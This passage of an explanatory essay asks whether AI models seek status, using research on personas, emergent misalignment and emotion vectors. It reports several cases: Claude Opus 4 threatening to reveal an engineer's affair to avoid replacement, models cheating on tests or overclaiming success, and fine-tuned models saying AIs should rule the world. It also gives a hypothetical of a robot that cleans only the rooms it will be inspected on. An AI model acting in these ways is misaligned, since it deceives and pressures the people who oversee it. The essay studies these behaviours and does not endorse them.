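| Modest helper | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Boastful expert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Bully | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.24, the overall chance of the credit-grabbing answer. Dividing each product by 0.24 gives the last column. The boastful expert's probability rises most, but the bully's also rises, from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the example contained nothing domineering. If the bully would threaten someone in 30% of disagreements and the other two never would, the model's expected rate of threats increases from 6% to 10%.

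More training of the same kind would eventually make the bully less likely. After a second credit-grabbing answer, the bully is at 0.36 and the boastful expert at 0.57. After ten, the bully is at 0.10 and the expert at 0.90. This happens because the expert grabs credit slightly more often than the bully (0.5 against 0.4), so each example multiplies the odds in the expert's favour by 1.25. If the bully grabbed credit more often than the expert, the same ten examples would produce a bully. The side effects of training therefore depend on which traits go together in the personas the model has learned, and small differences between those personas can have large effects.

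The context of an example also affects what a model learns from it. Suppose the user had asked for an absurdly boastful summary as a joke, and all three personas would have obliged with probability 0.9. The answer would then be no evidence of which persona was writing, and the probabilities would stay at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

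Real training makes many small adjustments to a model's parameters rather than calculating posteriors, and the model contains no list of three personas. Bayes' rule is a way to predict the direction of the resulting change, but it is much less reliable for predicting the size of that change.

### Emergent misalignment

The strongest reason to take the persona account seriously is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with code with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80%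 of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Some of these answers were about power. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AIs, one model wrote that AIs should rule the world and that humans should be enslaved. Other answers recommended hiring a hitman to kill a husband, or taking drugs from the medicine cabinet to relieve boredom.

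Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The effect also largely went away when the same insecure code came with a user's request for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the difference came from the intention the code seemed to reveal. The persona account predicts this result, since someone who secretly puts security flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a security class is probably a teacher.

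Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude went on to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked Claude to cheat, it no longer expressed this desire.

Neither result shows that a model had acquired a lasting desire for dominance. One of the eight main questions that Betley and colleagues asked is about a ruler of the world, so an answer about power is unsurprising. They also describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A person who wanted dominance would try to gain it over somebody, and advice about the medicine cabinet does not raise the speaker's rank. Betley and colleagues' finding does show that an unpleasant trait can spread well beyond the behaviour that developers trained.

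One critic objected that the persona account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the account might have predicted a sloppy Assistant rather than a malicious one. Its defenders replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate because there was no apparent reason for them. The critic disagreed, noting that real programmers often turn off file permissions just to make an error message go away.

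The critic has a point, and it also applies to the bully in the worked example, whose probability rose only because the example gave credit-grabbing a probability of 0.4. If most people who grab credit are otherwise pleasant, the bully's probability should barely change. Predictions made before an experiment would be much better evidence than explanations made after it.

### Did pretraining supply the personas?

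The account requires the relevant personas to exist before post-training begins, and there is now fairly good evidence that they do. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the open model OLMo-3 saved at different points in pretraining. They had each copy continue text about a character with some trait, such as a man who "operates with intent to cause harm", and text about a character with the opposite trait. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in one case from its average in the other. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in that activity that corresponds to the trait.

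Researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from copies of a model saved during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, though humour took much longer than evil. When the researchers added vectors from these early copies to the finished assistant's activity, the assistant showed more of the corresponding trait. Training on example answers weakened only the impolite persona. The evil and sycophantic personas weakened later, when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training seems to weaken personas without removing them. The same method could be used to look for dominance and prestige, which were not among the four traits studied.

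Other work connects these early personas to emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of bad training data and already present in the model before that training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. This worked even when they took that activity from the pretrained model. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a model that had no post-training.

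The closest link to dominance comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret, to pick out about 30 features per model that the harmful training had strengthened or weakened. When they turned up these features one at a time in models trained only on good advice, about a fifth were each enough to cause misalignment, and one produced it in 62% of answers.

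Most of these features involved the pursuit of power and control. When the researchers turned one up, the model produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me." They labelled another "Machiavellian Strategist". However, they had deliberately favoured features that looked harmful, manipulative or mocking, so the group was likely to include some domineering ones. Features drawn at random from the same pool almost never caused misalignment, so turning up just any feature is unlikely to have the same effect.

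Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most strongly. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, and first-person stories of abuse, along with a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. This fits the idea that models encounter dominance largely through fiction and victims' accounts. The search doesn't prove that these pages created the features, because the models' training data is secret and the researchers had to use a public substitute.

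Training on the pages did not make the models coherently misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that produced nonsense 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same pages gave rates of around 10%, with far less nonsense. Questions and answers made from random pages had a smaller effect, about 4% in the model where those made from the villainous pages gave 10%. One interpretation is that the models had already learned the villain character in pretraining, and the question-and-answer format attached it to the Assistant. If so, a model can be trained on many stories about bullies without its Assistant becoming one, and a fairly small set of examples in which the Assistant acts like a bully is more dangerous. The plain pages might also have had less effect simply because chatbots are trained on a different format.

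Pretraining text can still affect the Assistant, particularly text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misaligned AI increased it. Post-training weakened these effects without eliminating them. This experiment is the best causal evidence for the imitation route, because the researchers changed the text and then measured the models. But the added documents were synthetic and described AI systems, so we can't infer from them how ordinary human boasting and bullying in pretraining text affect a model.

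Post-training also seems necessary to bring out what a model learns in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to give a persona good values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

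### Where the account is less certain

The persona account also predicts that an assistant will behave like a person in ways that nobody rewarded. Anthropic reports that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to employees in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged this promise, but a human office worker might well make it. Assistants also express distress when they get stuck. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models encode emotions equally well before and after post-training, which suggests that pretraining is the source.

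For status, the equivalent would be an Assistant that defends its work too strongly after criticism, or plays down a rival's work, when training had rewarded neither behavior. A stricter test would use the patterns found in people. In the questionnaires of Suessenbach and colleagues, the desire for dominance correlated with verbal aggression, and the desire for prestige correlated with fear of losing reputation. If models learn whole personas, training one to say that it enjoys bending others to its will should make it more aggressive in unrelated conversations, with less effect on how much concern it expresses about its reputation. If the traits changed in some other pattern, that would be evidence against the persona account.

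Emergent misalignment also has an explanation that doesn't rely on personas. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training on different kinds of bad advice pushes a model in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that models learn to be broadly bad because this is easier to learn in training than being bad in only one area. Both explanations may be right, as becoming a familiar villain could be easy for a model that has already learned the character from human text. But under the persona account, side effects should follow the combinations of traits found in human writing, whereas ease of training could produce combinations that no human character has.

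Misaligned models do not always have a consistent character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned AI systems. This counts against the idea that all misaligned models adopt the same villainous persona. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because many human villains also say they are good people. Asking a model whether it wants status is therefore a poor way to find out.

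The biggest open question is whether anything besides the Assistant persona has goals. The underlying model might have alien goals of its own and wear the Assistant as a mask, or it might be a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. There are also possibilities between these extremes. For example, a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep people's attention, even though none of its personas did. A system could similarly learn to impress people without any of its characters wanting to, and studying the Assistant's personality would not reveal this.

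Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised it a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a task it dislikes if the coin landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. This could mean that the underlying model has preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits affect how it writes other characters. Anthropic is confident that personas explain an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that they explain all of it, or that they will still explain it as post-training gets longer.

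### Would a helpful Assistant prefer prestige to dominance?

If the Assistant does learn to seek status, there are reasons to expect it to prefer prestige to dominance. Developers want an assistant that is knowledgeable, polite and useful, and most of these qualities earn people prestige. Researchers who mapped personas inside several models found the Assistant close to helpful, professional human characters. According to Körner and colleagues' summary of the research, prestige in people is associated with agreeableness, and dominance with aggression and low agreeableness. In novels, dominance belongs to the antagonists, whom post-training is meant to suppress. So training a model on a polite expert answer should raise the probability of a respected doctor persona far more than that of a gangster persona.

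This argument is about which kind of status would suit the Assistant, but a helpful character may not want status at all. Good librarians, for example, do not generally seek admiration, and the modest helper in the worked example began with a probability of 0.6.

A model that learns to desire prestige could also learn some desire for dominance, since the two desires overlapped in the questionnaires of Suessenbach and colleagues. The link looks weaker in writing. In a study by Körner and colleagues, strangers judged people from short texts, and their ratings of dominance and prestige correlated at only 0.21 for general self-descriptions and 0.15 for professional ones. If models learn the association as it appears in text, training that encourages prestige seeking should encourage dominance seeking only slightly.

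The Assistant is also an AI, and Anthropic names two of the best-known AIs in fiction, HAL 9000 and the Terminator, as unfortunate role models. In a test that Fortune (2025) describes, Claude Opus 4 learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most versions of the scenario, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic later said it believed the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic added that its post-training at the time neither worsened nor reduced the problem.

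Blackmail is a dominance tactic, and here a generally helpful assistant used it, so a helpful persona does not rule out threats. The case is weaker evidence that Claude preferred dominance to prestige, because Claude made the threat to avoid being replaced, and there is no sign that it wanted the engineer to defer to it afterwards.

The blackmail test couldn't settle whether the default Assistant favours prestige over dominance, because its designers left Claude only two real options, to accept replacement or to make the threat. A fairer test would give the Assistant an ordinary disagreement in which showing expertise and intimidating someone were equally likely to work. The expectation that it favours prestige would be wrong if it chose intimidation as often as expertise across many such tasks, or if training an assistant to sound more expert made it more threatening as well as more boastful.

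## Whether status seeking needs emotion-like machinery

In people, pride, envy and the fear of losing face drive much of the competition for rank. Some researchers argue that an AI has no reason to seek rank because it lacks the drives that evolution gave people. Others expect a model trained on human text to pick up something that works like those feelings. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported representations of emotions inside Claude, including one for pride, so experiments can now test part of this dispute.

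### The argument from evolution

In 2019, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that an AI would not want to take over the world. They define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but intelligence does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their basic goals, survival and reproduction, by building them into the nervous system as instincts. Intelligence helped our often violent primate ancestors dominate others and have more offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together. But AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

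LeCun and Zador's best evidence is a comparison of males and females of the same species. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. If the sexes are about equally intelligent, something else must explain the difference, and they suggest testosterone. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no evidence for this.

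This is a good argument that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. But a system that never evolved could still have the drive if something other than natural selection can produce it, and LeCun and Zador do not argue that nothing else can.

A language model could come to seek status in at least two ways without having evolved. It learns from text written by people who did evolve, and rank may help it reach some other goal, which requires no emotion. LeCun and Zador also assume that people set an AI's goals. Developers choose the training text and the rewards, but the model doesn't always end up with the goals they intended. Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code, and some of the models then said that AIs should rule the world.

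The argument also covers only dominance. An AI could want admiration without wanting control over anyone, and the example of the elephants doesn't help determine whether an AI would want admiration.

### Byrnes's three forecasts

Byrnes traces pride to approval reward, a brain signal he has proposed, which makes other people's good opinion feel good. He agrees that intelligence alone does not produce such a drive. But in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), he makes different forecasts for different kinds of AI.

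Byrnes is not surprised that language models show some of the behaviour typical of approval reward, because they get much of their behaviour from imitating humans, and nearly all humans have approval reward. Some researchers find this behaviour reassuring, while others think it is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence.

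A reinforcement-learning agent, such as the Go program AlphaZero, learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Byrnes expects powerful agents of this kind to have no approval reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that, because researchers have not worked out all the details of how approval reward works in humans, and an AI does not grow up at human speed, with a human body, in a human society. Competitive pressure could also discourage developers from trying.

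An ideal utility maximiser is a theoretical agent that gives every possible outcome a score, U, and always acts to make the expected score as high as possible. Byrnes thinks approval reward cannot fit into such an agent under the usual assumptions, because of how the agent would judge its own desires. To the agent, the value of having a desire D is

E[U | D] − E[U | not D],

which is the expected score if it has the desire minus the expected score if it doesn't. An agent that wants to cure cancer will want to go on wanting this, because the desire makes a cure more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether D is an admirable desire to have. People do care about that. They can want sweets and wish that they didn't, and Byrnes attributes most such wishes to a reward for having the desires that would impress their friends and idols. An ideal maximiser might still seek status if that led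 to better outcomes, but it would take no pride in it.

Byrnes also argues that an ordinary reward would not produce pride. Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes predicts that the robot would learn to want you to notice it following the rules, rather than to value being a rule-follower, and that it would be willing to deceive you.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A robot has ten rooms to clean, and you inspect three of them. It gets 1 point for each clean room you see and loses 0.2 points for the effort of cleaning each room. If it cleans all ten, it gets 3 − 2 = 1 point. If it can predict which three you will inspect and cleans only those, it gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. Now suppose the robot also gets 0.5 points for each room it cleans that you don't inspect, because it imagines your approval. Cleaning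 all ten rooms now gets it 3 + 3.5 − 2 = 4.5 points, while cleaning only the inspected ones still gets it 2.4.

You press the button based only on what you see. In Byrnes's theory, the brain's reward also depends on what a person is thinking, which is how people can feel proud when they are alone. It also matters that you press the button in secret, because Byrnes thinks a robot that could see you press it would come to want it pressed and would eventually grab the button.

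None of these forecasts quite fits chatbots. They learn from human text and then from the ratings of judges, who usually see only what the model has written. If the ratings work like the button, post-training could produce a model that wants to look good to its judges, which is close to wanting a good reputation. But post-training may instead strengthen whichever of the model's personas would have written the preferred reply, and some personas would take pride in honest work. Byrnes's argument does not show which effect is larger.

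### How researchers found emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion-like machinery inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate", "proud", "envious" and "contemptuous". For each word, Claude wrote stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as two colleagues competing for the same promotion. The researchers told Claude not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and setting.

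The researchers then ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. They averaged the activity over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for that emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across emotions:

v(proud) = average activity for "proud" − average activity across all 171 emotions.

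The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with the emotion. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral conversations to reduce interference from unrelated content.

Several of the "proud" stories are about status. In one, a restaurant owner with a second Michelin star invites a long-lost half-sister on a busy Friday night so that she can see who is in charge. In another, an office worker notices that colleagues now step aside in the hallway. But in a third, a student is delighted that an essay about a learning disability has helped other people. The vector therefore probably mixes authentic pride, which in people is associated with prestige, and hubristic pride, which is associated with dominance.

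To test whether a vector affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's activity while the model was running, a technique called steering. In symbols, they replaced the activity h at a given layer with

h + s × N × v,

where v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, N is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

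Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude toward an emotion made it act somewhat as a person with that emotion might. They call this a functional emotion and do not claim that Claude feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, compares Claude to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

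### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

The researchers wrote short descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between two at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, like a chess player's rating from wins and losses. They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were as it read the description. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

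To test whether the vectors affected Claude's choices, the researchers steered it at a strength of 0.5 while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering towards "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity previously chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those that correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest steering effects (r = 0.85).

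Steering this strongly may make Claude misread the options, which could explain some of the change in preference. When steered towards "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it stopped mentioning fraud and wrote about making somebody's day brighter.

A few of the activities concern status, though the study does not analyse them as a group. The table gives their scores, with one neutral activity for comparison.

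| Activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Openly admit being uncertain or possibly wrong | 2885 | 2311 |
| Be trusted with something important | 2465 | 2003 |
| Be genuinely thanked for helping | 2334 | 2177 |
| Be corrected after making a mistake | 1833 | 1511 |
| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 | 1323 |
| Accumulate resources and influence over time | 1350 | 1648 |
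| Have its competence doubted | 1162 | 1321 |
| Be compared unfavourably to another AI system | 1070 | 1077 |
| Be treated purely as a tool, with no acknowledgement | 984 | 966 |

Claude greatly preferred being trusted and thanked to being outdone or unacknowledged, as a person who wanted prestige would. It ranked gaining influence just below formatting spreadsheets, which does not look like a desire for power. Before post-training, the model had ranked influence well above spreadsheets. The researchers scored the pretrained model slightly differently, so the order within each column is more reliable than a comparison between columns.

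Simpler explanations could account for Claude's apparent taste for prestige. Being thanked usually means having helped, so Claude may be choosing to help rather than to be thanked. Its favourite of all 64 activities was admitting uncertainty, which someone anxious to look competent would be unlikely to choose, though post-training may have taught it to give that answer. Claude was also choosing between one-line descriptions, and its choices had no consequences.

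The "hostile" vector was nearly as active when Claude read about an unfavourable comparison with another AI (0.012) as when it read about providing instructions for bioweapons (0.015). The vector responds to hostile situations in general, so this may reflect the unfriendliness of the comparison rather than something like the anger people feel when their status is threatened. The "proud" vector would have been more informative, but the study does not report how active it was for each activity.

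### Warmth and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied prompts in which users made very unlikely claims. The "loving" vector was most active in the parts of Claude's replies that went along with the user. One user believed a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was strongly active while Claude wrote about the comfort of a meaningful pattern, and less active when it then explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

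Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can mislead people, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness to see whether it came true. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it told the user not to fear this gift and to paint joy and healing. When steered away from "loving" by the same amount, it rejected the claim more bluntly than it had without steering.

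In the experiments that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, people flattered more when trying to be liked than when trying to look competent. Claude's flattery similarly increased with warmth, which makes it weaker evidence of a desire for prestige. However, "calm" also increased flattery, and calm people are not necessarily trying to be liked.

The vectors may also work more superficially, by changing word choice. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering arousal, the intensity of an emotion, in three smaller models changed how often they refused requests and how sycophantic they were. It proposes that words typical of refusals go with particular levels of arousal and pleasantness, so steering makes those words more or less likely. If the same happens in Claude, steering it towards "loving" might suppress words that express disagreement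 without giving it any new aim.

### Pride, envy and contempt

The study contains some scattered evidence about pride, envy and contempt, but it does not tie any of them to behaviour that would gain or protect status.

When the researchers sorted the 171 vectors into ten clusters, "proud" was in the same cluster as "smug", "triumphant", "greedy" and "vengeful", which Claude named Competitive Pride. "Contemptuous" was in a cluster of hostile emotions and "envious" in one of despair and shame. So the model represents pride as closer to rivalry than to gratitude or contentment. This result is about the concept of pride in Claude's stories, and a model could have that concept without ever competing with anyone.

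Steering Claude towards "proud" had little effect in short tests. When asked how it felt, Claude said without boasting that it was ready to help and found satisfaction in assisting others. In another test, the researchers used a "proud" vector taken from dialogues instead of stories, and Claude answered a plain greeting with text that read like advertising for "sophisticated AI solutions". This was the closest example of self-promotion in the study, but it was a single, barely coherent reply.

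The "proud" vector also became active without steering. When a user gushed about getting to talk to an AI, the vector was active mainly in Claude's warm reply, not in the user's message. A person would probably feel a little proud in that situation, so we would expect this activity if Claude were imitating people. It doesn't show that Claude was trying to win the user's admiration.

Post-training appears to have reduced pride and related emotions. The researchers compared the pretrained and finished models just before each began a reply, on both ordinary and emotionally charged prompts. The activity of "smug" fell by 0.026, "contemptuous" by 0.014, "proud" by 0.011 and "envious" by 0.007, while "brooding" rose by 0.040. "Embarrassed" and "humiliated" also fell, so shame did not simply replace pride. When a user called the finished model basically perfect, it disagreed and wrote that the praise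 made it a bit uncomfortable. This modesty is hard to interpret because prestigious people often make a show of humility too.

Claude's emotion vectors may parallel the way people defer to those with status. The researchers made separate vectors for the speaker's emotions and for those of the other person in a conversation, then compared them. The vector for the other person being proud was closest to those for the speaker being amazed, surprised and thankful, while the vector for the other person being angry was closest to those for the speaker being sorry, guilty and docile. This looks like admiration for the prestigious and submission to the dominant. Steering gives some support for the submission part, since Claude apologised in response to a simple greeting when steered as though the user were angry. However, the similarities were only about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical directions,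 and they may reflect how Claude wrote the dialogues used in the study. They also concern how a model might defer to others, which is different from wanting others to defer to it.

Blackmail is a dominance tactic, so its emotional causes are relevant here. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the test in which Claude Opus 4 had threatened to reveal an affair. The copy blackmailed someone in 22% of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led Claude to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The effect of desperation suggests that Claude was trying to avoid being replaced, not to gain rank. The released version almost never blackmails anyone in this test, partly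 because it often recognises that it is being tested.

### Are the vectors really emotions?

A person who wants status will still want it next month. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in Claude. The emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. If Claude was writing a story, they tracked the characters' emotions, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the user, the Assistant and anyone else.

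The researchers looked directly for a lasting state by training a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had. When the speaker was hiding the emotion, the classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. A model can also reactivate the same emotion by using earlier parts of a conversation.

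A model could have a status motive without a lasting state, because a disposition doesn't have to be active all the time. The model's parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, so something like wounded pride could become active whenever a user criticised its work and disappear in between. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the study's results don't rule it out.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that Anthropic found concepts of emotions in Claude rather than emotions. In their view, emotions help people interpret a situation and then reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude picks up the emotional significance of a situation. But brain studies have not found a consistent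 pattern of activity for each human emotion, so they think a consistent "fear" vector looks like a learned meaning. They also say that Claude's vectors alter its output without narrowing its attention or changing its motivation.

Their distinction is useful, because a model needs a concept of pride to write about proud people, and having that concept isn't evidence of a desire for status. Their claim about attention is less secure. A language model's computation has a fixed structure, but its internal activity affects which earlier words it draws on, and steering changes that activity. The study did not measure whether emotion vectors narrow this selection, so it can't rule this out. The preference results could also count as a change in motivation, although the change was brief and the researchers induced it artificially.

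A different criticism is that the vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot tell an emotion from the circumstances that usually accompany it. The "desperate" vector might represent having little time and only one way out. Steering with it would still change the model's behaviour, because the model would act as if it were in that situation. Likewise, the "proud" vector might represent succeeding in front of an audience. Steering towards it could then make the model talk confidently, as if it had just succeeded, even if it had no wish to impress people.

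Hollowell (2026) reproduced part of this work in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeating the extraction with 205,200 new stories on Gemma 2 27B, an open model that had no post-training. As in Claude, the main difference between the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.72, against 0.81 in Claude). The correlation with arousal ratings was as strong as in Claude (r = 0.67), but it appeared only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The result supports the idea that these representations come from pretraining. However, Claude also wrote the new stories, and Hollowell studied how the vectors are arranged, not how they affect behaviour.

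In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tested steering on nine much smaller open models. According to an independent classifier, the emotion in the text shifted in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases, so emotional tone is fairly easy to steer. But Anthropic's method of extracting the vectors did not clearly separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions in any model, and even the vectors for "happy" and "sad" pointed in somewhat similar directions. These replications did not test the effects on blackmail and sycophancy, which are more important.

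### Is emotion-like machinery necessary?

Behaviour that raises or protects a reputation does not need anything like pride. The robot that cleans only the inspected rooms is protecting its reputation, and it needs only a reward and a way to predict inspections. Byrnes allows that someone could seek prestige purely as a means to an end. One of his readers described how an intelligent sociopath might seek it, either because admired people get access to things that others control or because prestige works like the score in a game.

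In Byrnes's theory, wanting status for its own sake requires a reward that depends on a person's thoughts, which a model trained only on its visible output would lack. But people may also learn to value status itself because it brings them other things, and a model might do the same, or copy the desire from human text. Nobody has shown that acquiring the desire in any of these ways requires a representation of pride to be active when the model acts.

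Researchers could test this by giving a model the programming job with one failing check and steering it away from "proud", "smug" and "embarrassed" while it writes its report. If it claimed success just as often, those representations would not be necessary for its overclaiming. Steering can have a large effect, as in the blackmail experiment, where steering away from "desperate" eliminated blackmail. But steering towards "calm" did too, so the researchers would also need to try unrelated vectors before concluding that pride in particular was responsible.

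### Is it sufficient?

A model can represent pride without seeking status. Any model that predicts novels well probably needs to represent pride, just as it needs to represent hunger and tiredness. Activating the representation may not make a model seek status either, since Claude did not boast when the researchers steered it towards "proud" and asked how it felt.

That was a very short test, and an emotion vector can affect what a model does without showing in what it writes. When Claude faced programming tests that no honest solution could pass, changing the steering along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1 raised its rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. In one case where it cheated, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Pride could similarly make a model's reports less honest without making them sound boastful.

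A better test would steer a model towards "proud" as it reports on the failing check, and compare the result with steering towards "happy", since any pleasant emotion might make a report more positive. The test would also vary whether the report affects the model's reputation. If steering towards "proud" increased false claims of success more than steering towards "happy" did, and mainly when the report affected the model's reputation, activating pride-like machinery would be enough to make that model seek status.

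## Status as a means to other goals

An agent with nothing like pride could still seek status as an instrumental goal, which is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Suppose a software agent's only goal is to get a repair into a company's payment system by Friday. If the engineers trust it, they will approve its changes quickly. If other agents defer to it, it will get the test server first, and if people are afraid to cross it, nobody will block the repair. An agent with a quite different goal would have much the same reasons to want trust, deference or fear.

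Seeking status as a means to other goals is a special case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. The usual examples are staying in operation and gathering resources. LeCun and Zador's point that AI lacks an evolved drive to dominate does not count against this argument, which requires only that an agent have a goal and some ability to plan.

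In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. The objection is fairly strong for a model that writes one reply and stops, since it has little use for a reputation. It is weaker for an agent that works on a task for hours, because trust it earns early can help it later. Even then, the agent could ignore its reputation and just do better work. At most, instrumental convergence implies that a capable planner will seek status when status is an easy way to achieve its goals.

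### When prestige pays better than dominance

Whether prestige or dominance is the better means depends on the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs a partner's help. It can get 5 points' worth per dealing by making threats, or 3 by showing that it is good at the job, but it must first lose 4 points proving its skill. A partner who is free to leave stays for two dealings with a threatening agent and ten with a respected one.

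| Situation | Threats | Proven skill |
|---|---|---|
| One dealing | 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
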